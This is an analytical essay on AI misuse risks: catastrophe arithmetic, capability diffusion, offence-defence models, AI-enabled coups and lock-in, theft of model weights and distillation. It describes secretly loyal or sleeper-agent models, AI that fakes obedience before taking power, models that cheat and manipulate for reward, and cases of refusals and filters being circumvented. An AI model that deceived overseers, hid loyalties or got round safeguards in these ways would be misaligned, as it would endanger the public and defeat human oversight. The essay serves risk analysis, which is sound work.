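When the yearly risk of catastrophe is small, it is roughly each actor's chance of causing one (*p*) times the number of actors (*N*). If the number of actors grows from a thousand to a million, each actor's chance must fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million to keep the risk at 1 per cent a year. Bostrom similarly argues that if nuclear weapons were easy to make, hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city. He thinks this almost follows from the law of large numbers. In any large population, someone will have a motive, such as hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about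 what would happen.

The formula gives every actor the same *p*, but in reality the chances differ, and the risk depends roughly on their sum. A million more users who would never hurt anyone, or who couldn't if they tried, add nothing to the risk, while one capable fanatic might raise it. The number of people with a chatbot subscription is therefore a bad value for *N*. A better value is the number of people who can get a model to do the dangerous task, and *p* still has to account for each person's will, skill, materials and luck.

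It also treats *p* as known, which can make a large difference. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the weapon is beyond anyone's reach, whatever AI they have, and a 10 per cent chance that each actor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The average *p* is still 1 in 100,000. But with a million actors, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 per cent, which is still appalling, instead of nearly 100 per cent, because most of the uncertainty is about the technology and applies to everyone at once. The near-certainty in the table depends on knowing that the weapon works.

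Actors are not independent either, because they copy one another, use the same models and fail for the same reasons. Bostrom expects a first nuclear attack to put the idea in many more people's minds. Such copying clusters attacks, so for a given average *p*, more years pass without any attack, but the years with attacks have more of them.

Finally, the formula leaves out defenders' ability to learn. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines reinforced cockpit doors and passengers stopped assuming that hijackers would let them live, so the same method became much harder to repeat. If attacks are bad but survivable, *p* may fall after each one. But attackers learn too, and learning doesn't help if the first successful attack is the catastrophe. Pandemics dominate the discussion of type-1 risk partly because, unlike most crimes, a single release of a sufficiently bad pathogen might give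 society no chance to adapt.

### How dangerous capabilities spread

In practice *N* grows over time, because any given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper to reach. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify pictures with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give two causes for this fall in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for that level of accuracy every nine months. Together, those rates would make training about 160 times cheaper in four years, which is close to the actual 200-fold fall.

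In one model, cheaper computing has two effects. Reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money each year, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). But a fixed amount of money also buys better performance each year (the performance effect), so those who spend the most move ahead too. If everyone benefits equally from the improvements, followers gain capabilities that leaders already had, while leaders discover new ones. Leaders may pull further ahead, since they have tended to raise their spending faster than others and can keep some of their algorithms secret.

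According to Pilz and colleagues, dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and reach others later. In the meantime, developers can report the capabilities they find, and governments and companies can prepare. The leading developers could also use their better models for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them.

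But a permanent lead doesn't guarantee lasting protection. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. Some harmful tasks may be similar. Once a model is good enough to help somebody carry out a particular attack, a much better model elsewhere doesn't make it less useful to the attacker. The better model helps only if its owner can use it to build a defence, and Pilz and colleagues warn that this may be difficult in biotechnology even with superior AI.

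How long the interval lasts depends on how the capability spreads. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes five developments that weaken control based on large data centres: smaller models, models hidden from regulators, models that users augment after release, decentralised training and open-weight models. Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, in 2029 it would cost about as much as a family car to train a model that matches the best of 2024. Kembery adds that progress in shrinking models may run into unknown limits.

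Few can afford to train a capable AI model, but anyone with suitable hardware can download and run one whose weights have been released. The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since the start of the year. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

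The delay is somewhat longer for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The gap between open and closed models has varied. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before Llama-3-405B, an open-weight model, matched the closed GPT-4. But DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months. Such averages are based on test scores, which imperfectly measure what a model can do in a real attack, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be much longer or shorter.

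Even so, they give an idea of how much warning there might be. If a closed model acquired a dangerous skill in January and open-weight models lagged by the same four to seven months, anyone could download a model with that skill starting sometime between May and August. At first many people would lack the hardware to run it, since the largest models need expensive specialised chips, but that delay is also limited. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

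All of this depends on companies continuing to publish their best weights. If they stopped, decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute computers over the internet, might become more important. In its fully developed form, nobody is in charge. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish this from distributed training, in which one company spreads a training run over several of its data centres. New algorithms make decentralised training possible by letting the machines exchange information up to about 500 times less often. In one training run, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

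By 2025 start-ups had used such methods to train models with about ten billion parameters on machines in different continents, though the models did worse on tests than others of their size. None of the systems was yet fully decentralised. Kryś and colleagues expect the big cloud companies to keep their lead, since they can adopt any useful new method and still have far more chips. A truly decentralised network would pose a particular danger because it would have no central operator, which might leave the authorities with nobody to order to shut it down. Someone who runs a downloaded model at scale still needs a data centre, which the authorities can find and close. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralisation, including protection against a few companies or states holding all the power.

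### Whether defenders can keep up

More capable AI reaches defenders as well as attackers. If both become ten times more productive, it isn't obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe study this question with simple models, one of which concerns software flaws that the defender hasn't yet discovered. Let *V* be the total number of flaws, *A* the number the attacker's effort uncovers, and *D* the number the defender's effort uncovers. Each side finds flaws at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of useful flaws is

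*A × (V − D) / V*.

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. This rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. Growth in investment therefore favours the attacker at first, while the defence still has many gaps, and later favours the defender, who can close those that remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because France could then have extended its fortifications along the Belgian border.

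The software model has only one attacker, but more can be added. Suppose the defender has found five of the ten flaws and each attacker independently finds one of the ten at random. On average, a single attacker will find 0.5 of the flaws the defender missed. Ten attackers will find 3.3 different ones between them, and fifty will find nearly all five. If the defender has found all ten, the number of attackers makes no difference. Wide access is therefore most dangerous while defenders have yet to find many of the flaws, and far less dangerous if they can find nearly all of them.

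Defenders may not reach that point. The model leaves out new flaws, but real software keeps changing, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes showed the attacker where to look, so finding flaws first helps defenders much less if fixes are slow to reach users.

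One effect of automation favours defence. People who search for software flaws by hand tend to find different ones, whereas similar AI tools may find many of the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap helps the defender, because an attacker is more likely to find a flaw the defender has already found. A software company with early access to the best closed model could search its code for flaws months before an open-weight model of similar ability exists.

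Investment eventually favours defence only if a fully defended point is nearly safe and the defender can cover every point by spending enough. Ships defending themselves against missiles probably don't meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its target 80 per cent of the time, ten interceptors fired at ten missiles let two through on average, and a hundred fired at a hundred let twenty through. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think drone swarms might be different because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

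They left attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism to future work. By their conditions, biology looks unfavourable for defenders. Complete coverage would mean protecting nearly everyone, or catching every outbreak early, against an agent that nobody may have seen before. This is possible in principle, and AI may speed up the development of vaccines and tests. But factories still have to make them and people have to receive them, while a contagious pathogen spreads without further effort by the attacker. Their model supports some long-run optimism about software but much less about disease.

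### Intent and competence

Sceptics of this argument can point out that individuals and small groups have long had dangerous technology and have not devastated civilisation. Few people want to kill on an enormous scale, and far fewer are also able to.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the usual example. It was well resourced and had members with scientific training. Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people, far short of what the cult hoped to achieve. Its history is evidence that even some organised groups with money want to cause a catastrophe, and that intent and money were not enough for them to do so.

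The historical record puts only a loose limit on the danger, however. If the yearly chance of a civilisation-scale attack by a private group has been constant since 1945, about eighty years without one rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only yearly chances above about 3.7 per cent. A chance just below that limit would make an attack more likely than not within twenty years. The true chance was probably far lower because such attacks were extremely difficult, but AI may make them easier.

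The standard reply to the sceptics is therefore that AI supplies the missing competence. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has the skill and means for a catastrophic attack, and that skill is unrelated to intent. On average, fewer than one of those 8,000 people would then be capable of an attack. If AI raised the share with the skill and means to one in a hundred, about 80 would be. Apart from Bostrom's estimate, these figures are invented for illustration, but they show that AI could create a sizeable group of capable attackers without making anyone more malicious.

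Skill and the intent to cause harm are probably related. Becoming an expert in virology takes years of work among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and it gives a person a career to lose. This may have made skill and intent coincide less often than they would by chance. An AI system that stands in for the expert removes the need for both the years of training and the colleagues.

How far AI can already do this depends on the task. The hacktivist who used Claude against political parties did work that Anthropic thinks would once have needed a team, so the reply has some support for digital attacks. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with mid-2025 models did no better at the full sequence of virus work than novices with only the internet. Written advice doesn't supply manual skill, equipment or the patience to repeat a failed experiment, and an AI system can't recruit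 reliable accomplices or stop a paranoid leader from making bad decisions. If such problems held Aum Shinrikyo back, better advice would have helped it less than the argument implies.

A single trial also tests one fixed model, while a real group could switch to better models as they are released. If downloadable models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, a group that began a year-long project today would be able to download a model better than today's best closed model before it finished.

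## How could a small group use AI to seize power and keep it?

A general or president who wants to overthrow the constitution usually lacks enough people willing to help. The case against concentrated AI is that it could do the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, just as AI could supply the skill that people who want to kill on an enormous scale usually lack.

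### Why rulers have needed other people

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that political power has rested on labour. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, but he writes here in a personal capacity. A state relies on soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy to maintain its monopoly on force, and it pays for them by taxing people's work. Rulers have had to bargain with these groups because any of them can withhold its help.

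Even dictators depend on other people to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes people's reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the commandos they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

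Accomplices can also expose a plot. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. Three accomplices would keep the secret with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, and twenty with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows how much secrecy a plotter would gain by replacing most of his accomplices with machines that wouldn't expose the plot.

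Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even an officer who would join a successful coup will stay out of one he expects to fail.

Ordinary people have some leverage over the state because it depends on their taxes. Governments funded by oil instead often become less accountable to their citizens, which economists call the resource curse. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. A general strike would also lose most of its force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that democracy is historically exceptional, and the conditions that have sustained it may not last.

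Power may also concentrate without anyone deliberately seizing it, as they would in a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition alone could push institutions to replace people with AI until humans had little influence left. An 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar describes a related outcome, in which elections continue and most people grow richer while a few oligarchs make the important decisions.

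### What could replace human support

Forethought is concerned with AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. It estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system if each needed no more computation than a human brain. The copies would work around the clock, and each might do a month's thinking in a day.

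The simplest danger is AI that openly obeys one person. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because many people would want AI in the army or the civil service to follow the law. But leaders have an interest in obedient systems even if they aren't planning a coup, and they have legitimate authority to demand them. A head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably insist that military robots take his orders. Suppose the designers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but don't specify which comes first. People may not notice the omission until he gives an illegal order, and the robots might then carry it out.

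It is hard to write a better rule. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, so a robot that refuses illegal orders has to side with one of them. A robot that refuses too readily is no use in a war. A government may also decide, if it expects a war, that badly vetted robots are a smaller risk than defeat.

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve an institution. Forethought thinks the likeliest person to create one is the head of a leading AI company or project. It could spread as follows:

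1. The head of the project replaces its engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions.
2. He orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation does the same to its successors.
4. The army buys one of the later systems, or uses one to design its weapons, and the loyalty enters the armed forces.

The decisive act in seizing power would have taken place inside a company, long before the army inspected the AI system it bought. Even a careful inspection might miss the problem, because the system could try hard to pass.

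Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But Forethought concedes that this kind of deception is still basic and easy to discover. Inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model would also take so much technical work today that colleagues would probably notice, though there might be no colleagues involved if AI did the work.

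Detection may also improve. The loyalty must survive in every new generation of models, which gives auditors repeated chances to catch it, and they need to succeed only once. They may still fail if the company's AI is much more capable than the auditors' own, or if they can't examine the model's inner workings and training data.

A small group also needs access to much better AI than anyone else has. If everyone had AI that could plan a coup, the plotters' opponents could use theirs to resist. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow, with fewer projects having it and fewer people within each project able to use it.

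Cost is the main pressure that concentrates AI development in a few projects. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. If AI then automates AI research, the first project to achieve this could pull far ahead. A government might also merge the leading projects to keep their work from terrorists and rival states, and a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

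Many employees of an AI project can currently use versions of the best models with few safety limits, because they need them for their work. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict this access. But a chief executive may be able to exempt himself, and a head of state may be able to demand access on national security grounds. Once AI does the research, employees will no longer need access. Outsiders might not know how good the model is, since companies had no duty to disclose the capabilities of internal models as of 2025, according to Forethought.

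Access to advanced AI can narrow without anyone plotting to seize power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials restricting frontier models to trusted partners and moving control of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. He thinks the security risks are real and the officials' motives innocuous, but he fears that the resulting concentration of power will become entrenched. Whoever later takes over the agencies or the companies will inherit that power, whatever their motives.

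Each of these developments makes the others easier. A chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can order it to insert secret loyalties. A president with exclusive access to the best AI can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether the ones already there would support him. A secretly loyal model can also create exclusive access by doing its best work for only one person and giving his opponents bad advice.

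In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a centralised American AI project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, so on his AI adviser's recommendation he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head has combat robots surround the White House. The scenario illustrates how someone who did not start out wanting to rule the country can arrive at a coup through a series of steps that each seem defensible to him.

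### From loyal machines to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

| Route | Who might use it | Does the army need to have deployed AI forces? | What stands in the way today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering AI forces that put one person's commands first | Head of state or senior officer | Yes | Human soldiers can refuse |
| Activating a secret loyalty in AI forces | Head of an AI project | Yes | Inserting one takes many people, and current deception is easy to discover |
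| Hacking AI forces | Anyone with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else | Yes | Few weapons can fight without soldiers |
| Building a private force quickly and in secret | Head of an AI company, head of state or senior officer | No | Building an army is slow, visible and takes many workers |

Plotters may be able to use AI to seize power even if only part of the army is automated, because they would not need to control all of it. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

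Forethought gives a reason to think a small group might be able to hack an entire robot force at once. If a single company's AI designs most of the weapons in a hurry, they may share much of their software, and a few flaws would then let an attacker into most of them. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk, although their weapons may still have components in common.

The secret build-out needs the most new technology, since AI would have to run factories as well as design weapons. In Forethought's example, a company uses AI to automate its own work and then much of industry. When the government tries to break up the company, its head has his robots make thousands of tiny drones, which he then uses against military and government officials.

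AI could also help people seize power by older methods. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, and many of them succeeded because potential opponents thought resistance was hopeless. AI could help plotters create that impression. Suppose most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few of them hack it and use it to tell all the others that the coup has broad support in the armed forces and has already succeeded. Without replacing any soldiers, the plotters have misled each of the other officers about what the rest will do.

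An elected leader could begin to seize power without a coup, through democratic backsliding, in which a head of government removes the checks on his own power while working within the political system. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader investigate every opponent for every minor offence. AI could also replace officials who might otherwise refuse an order or leak it, including those on an electoral commission. In extreme cases, backsliding ends with the leader dissolving the legislature.

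Backsliding seems the most plausible of these routes in the near term, because it needs no robots and much of the work is reading, writing and sorting files. A single Chinese intelligence office already uses AI to do investigative work that once took many teams of analysts. The leader would still need human police to make arrests and judges willing to convict.

### One attempt to estimate the odds

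*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives a roughly 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Forethought's newsletter published the post in November 2026, but the numbers are the author's own.

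Heads of government account for most of that probability. Two routes contribute more than any others: in one, an autocratic country pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, and in the other, a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the author thinks the government of the company's home country would probably notice the threat and could use its powers to block it.

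These routes differ somewhat from the coups that Forethought described in 2025. An autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies already rules at home, so he doesn't need a coup there. An alliance between a head of government and a company is dangerous because the company has the AI and the head of government controls the agencies that would otherwise stop the company.

The 23 per cent comes partly from direct guesses about the routes and partly from a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed guesses. The author calls them "gut estimates" and says their ranges are wide. Breaking a question into parts can expose a bad assumption, but it can't supply missing evidence. Small changes to the guesses can also change the result a lot, and nobody can reliably tell a 65 per cent chance from an 85 per cent one when the event has no precedent. If an imaginary route has five steps, each with a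 65 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole route has a probability of 0.65⁵, or about 12 per cent. With 75 per cent for each step the result is about 24 per cent, and with 85 per cent it is about 44 per cent.

The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI is reliably obedient. Someone who thinks the first is 80 per cent likely, and the second 50 per cent likely if the first happens, would multiply 23 per cent by 0.4 and get about 9 per cent. They would then have to add the chance that either condition fails and power still becomes extremely concentrated. The estimate also excludes a coup that leaves a dictator in charge of one country among many, since he would not control humanity's future.

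The total therefore deserves very little weight. The ranking of governments above companies deserves more, because people can examine the reason for it without accepting any of the numbers.

### Why a seizure might last

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks what brought down the totalitarian states of the twentieth century and what might let a future one survive. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian because the successors of Stalin and Mao chose to relax the system. Caplan therefore regards succession as a central weakness of such regimes. He also thinks that free and prosperous neighbours weaken them, because even members of the elite can see people living better elsewhere.

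Caplan considers a world government the most dangerous setting for totalitarianism because it would have no neighbours. New technology could reduce totalitarianism's other weaknesses. Longer lives for leaders would postpone succession, and better surveillance would make dissent easier to find. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more.

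AI workers and soldiers, which Caplan was not writing about, could help a dictator with both problems. His human heirs may not share his aims, whereas AI could keep following his instructions after his death. Dissent within the elite matters because rulers need an elite, but Forethought points out that a coup leader could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI. He would then have no inner circle to plot against him or talk him out of an atrocity.

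*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how long such an arrangement could last. People forget, reinterpret their ideals and die, so human institutions drift from their founders' aims. An AI system is digital, so computers can copy it without error and store it in many places. An institution run by AI could keep the original version of its goals, regularly check its current systems against that version, and restore any that had changed. Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it also had enough economic and military power to defend itself against everyone else.

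Such durability would be a great break with the past. If a regime has a constant 2 per cent chance of falling in any year, it lasts 50 years on average, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 600 million. For an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent, nearly thirty times lower. Solving the problem of succession would not be enough if war, rebellion or quarrels among the rulers remained likely.

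*AGI and Lock-in* describes what would be technically feasible, but somebody would still have to want to do it. A dictator may care about his own comfort and have no plans for the distant future. A ruling group of twenty people might never agree on which goals to preserve. Even a determined ruler would have to state his aims well enough to cover situations he had never imagined, or trust an AI system to interpret them.

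A usurper would probably be most vulnerable in the early years. His machines would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and the most advanced chips come mainly from one manufacturer in Taiwan. Until he could make everything at home or dominate his suppliers, he would depend on people in other countries, even if he no longer depended on his own citizens. Forethought argues, however, that a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States, could lead to control of the rest of the world if AI progress is fast enough to give that country extreme dominance.

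### Would it work?

A government can usually stop a company, because it has courts, police and an army, and can cut the power to a data centre. Leicht notes that nation states have kept their monopoly on force through successive technological revolutions by absorbing the new technology, from tanks to supercomputers. This is a good reason to worry less about company leaders than about heads of government, as nonplus does. But a government can stop a company only if it knows what the company has built and acts while its own forces are still stronger.

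It also offers no protection against the government, because if the state absorbs the best AI, whoever controls the state gains the power the company had. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* nonetheless leans towards having a government lead the first AGI project, because companies' governance structures were not designed to control political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. The 2025 coups report advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. A government could follow both pieces of advice by leading one project and leaving others independent, but it would then have less control over who obtains dangerous AI.

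Other countries would resist a bid for world domination. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns even 1 per cent. Taking over the world is therefore much harder than taking over a country. Rivals offer less protection if the leading country could attack before they caught up and built a defence, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality. A lead of a few months seems too short for that at ordinary rates of progress, but it might be enough if AI made years' worth of progress in that time.

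Rival states do much less to help the people of the country where the coup takes place. Foreign governments are unlikely to invade a nuclear-armed state to restore its constitution. Rivalry may even make a coup more likely, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy military AI before anyone has checked whose orders it will follow.

AI systems might refuse to take part. Today's models already turn down many harmful requests, and developers could train them to refuse to help with a coup. A model might be a better safeguard than a human soldier in some ways, since nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals, and some of the people most likely to attempt a coup have that control. Others may get past refusals by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks, as the GTG-1002 hackers did with Claude. Lobbying,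 legal research and searching for software flaws all have legitimate uses. Refusals are most useful against an official who can use a model but can't retrain it. Forethought wants developers to also audit models for secret loyalties and share capabilities more widely.

The simplest objection is that the necessary AI does not exist. Forethought agrees that all three of its risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and that two of them also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. Opinions differ greatly on how long this will take. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that an out-of-control swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027,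 and might succeed. He was talking about AI acting on its own, but systems able to do that could presumably also do it for a person they obeyed.

His date is early, and a robot army would also require factories, materials and years of testing, unless AI sped up that work too. There is a case for preparing now even if he is wrong, because it takes time to write rules for military AI and negotiate procurement contracts, and a leader who already has loyal machines has little reason to accept new limits. However, rules written too early may not fit the systems that are eventually built.

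Finally, the would-be dictator has to trust his AI. The argument so far depends on the AI doing what its controller wants, but Christiano says that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. A coup leader would struggle to catch this because most people would oppose his plan, so he could not let many of them supervise the systems carrying it out. He would also be giving those systems weapons and control of the state.

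Obviously disobedient AI might deter a prudent person from attempting a coup, and Forethought accepts that such AI is less likely to be used in one. But AI that only pretended to be obedient would not deter anyone. It might help its master seize power and then take power for itself when it no longer needed him, though the country would have lost its government even if the AI had stayed loyal.

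## Which kinds of misuse remain under either structure?

The dangers of wide access remain when only one actor has advanced AI, because that actor still has customers, employees and enemies. Tyranny also remains a danger when many actors have it, since each country still has one government and may have only one leading AI company.

### Customers and insiders

If a single company had the only advanced model and sold access to it, its customers could misuse it in all the ways that Anthropic's customers have misused Claude. Those customers might include governments and opposition movements. Anthropic traced one operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic linked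 another operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and talk to his contacts in his name.

A ban from a sole provider would limit a customer more than a ban does today, because no competitor would offer a model of similar quality. When Claude refused requests from the virus researchers described earlier, their service sent the requests to a competitor. But even under a sole provider, a banned customer could come back under a false name.

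Employees and contractors often have more access than customers do. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has a stronger internal model that it doesn't intend to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

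The contractors didn't take any model weights or access customer data. Using a model outside one's assigned work isn't misuse by itself, but someone who wanted help with a pathogen could have used the same key.

Companies can limit what their staff know and can access. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times story, reports that OpenAI staff working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms and kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection. These rules constrain employees much more than they constrain the head of the company, who can change them.

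### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights doesn't need an account or a job at the company, and can run the model without its filters. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief avoids the large cost and pays only the small one. RAND lists 38 ways to attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop:

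| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees | Few people with access; software that makes the weights hard to copy |
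| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users; eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for it. The levels are rough guides based largely on interviews with experts, who disagreed most about the top ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

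On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. Reuters said, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, that it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its questions.

Other evidence supports the rating, at least for Anthropic. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

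The companies replied to the Financial Times, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the story. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more and called for cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI. In Newsit's account, neither company disputes the rating. Newmoney's *Financial Times*, another Greek account, points out that the rating describes how well the defences would probably hold and is not evidence that anyone has stolen a model.

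Press accounts describe RAND's security level 3 as enough to stop ordinary criminals but not hostile states. It is also the lowest level that RAND designed to stop insiders, so a company just below it may be vulnerable to its own employees too. The company's own government might also steal the weights. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

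A sole holder of advanced AI has only one set of weights to protect from theft and can spend heavily on protecting it, but every foreign intelligence service will want that set. If each serious attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts would succeed is about 64 per cent. With ten comparable holders, each set of weights is less valuable to a thief, but the thief can choose the holder with the weakest security.

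Guarding a model's weights would not protect the knowledge of how to train it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employee can pass on some important techniques in a brief conversation. A rival who learns a technique still has to pay for the training, but may need much less computing power to catch up.

### Copying a model by questioning it

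In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers, which requires no break-in. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls it illicit when a competitor does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report accuses seven Chinese companies of such attacks. It attributes the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. These operators wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training, so they added an instruction to each request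 that made Claude write it out. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved to another.

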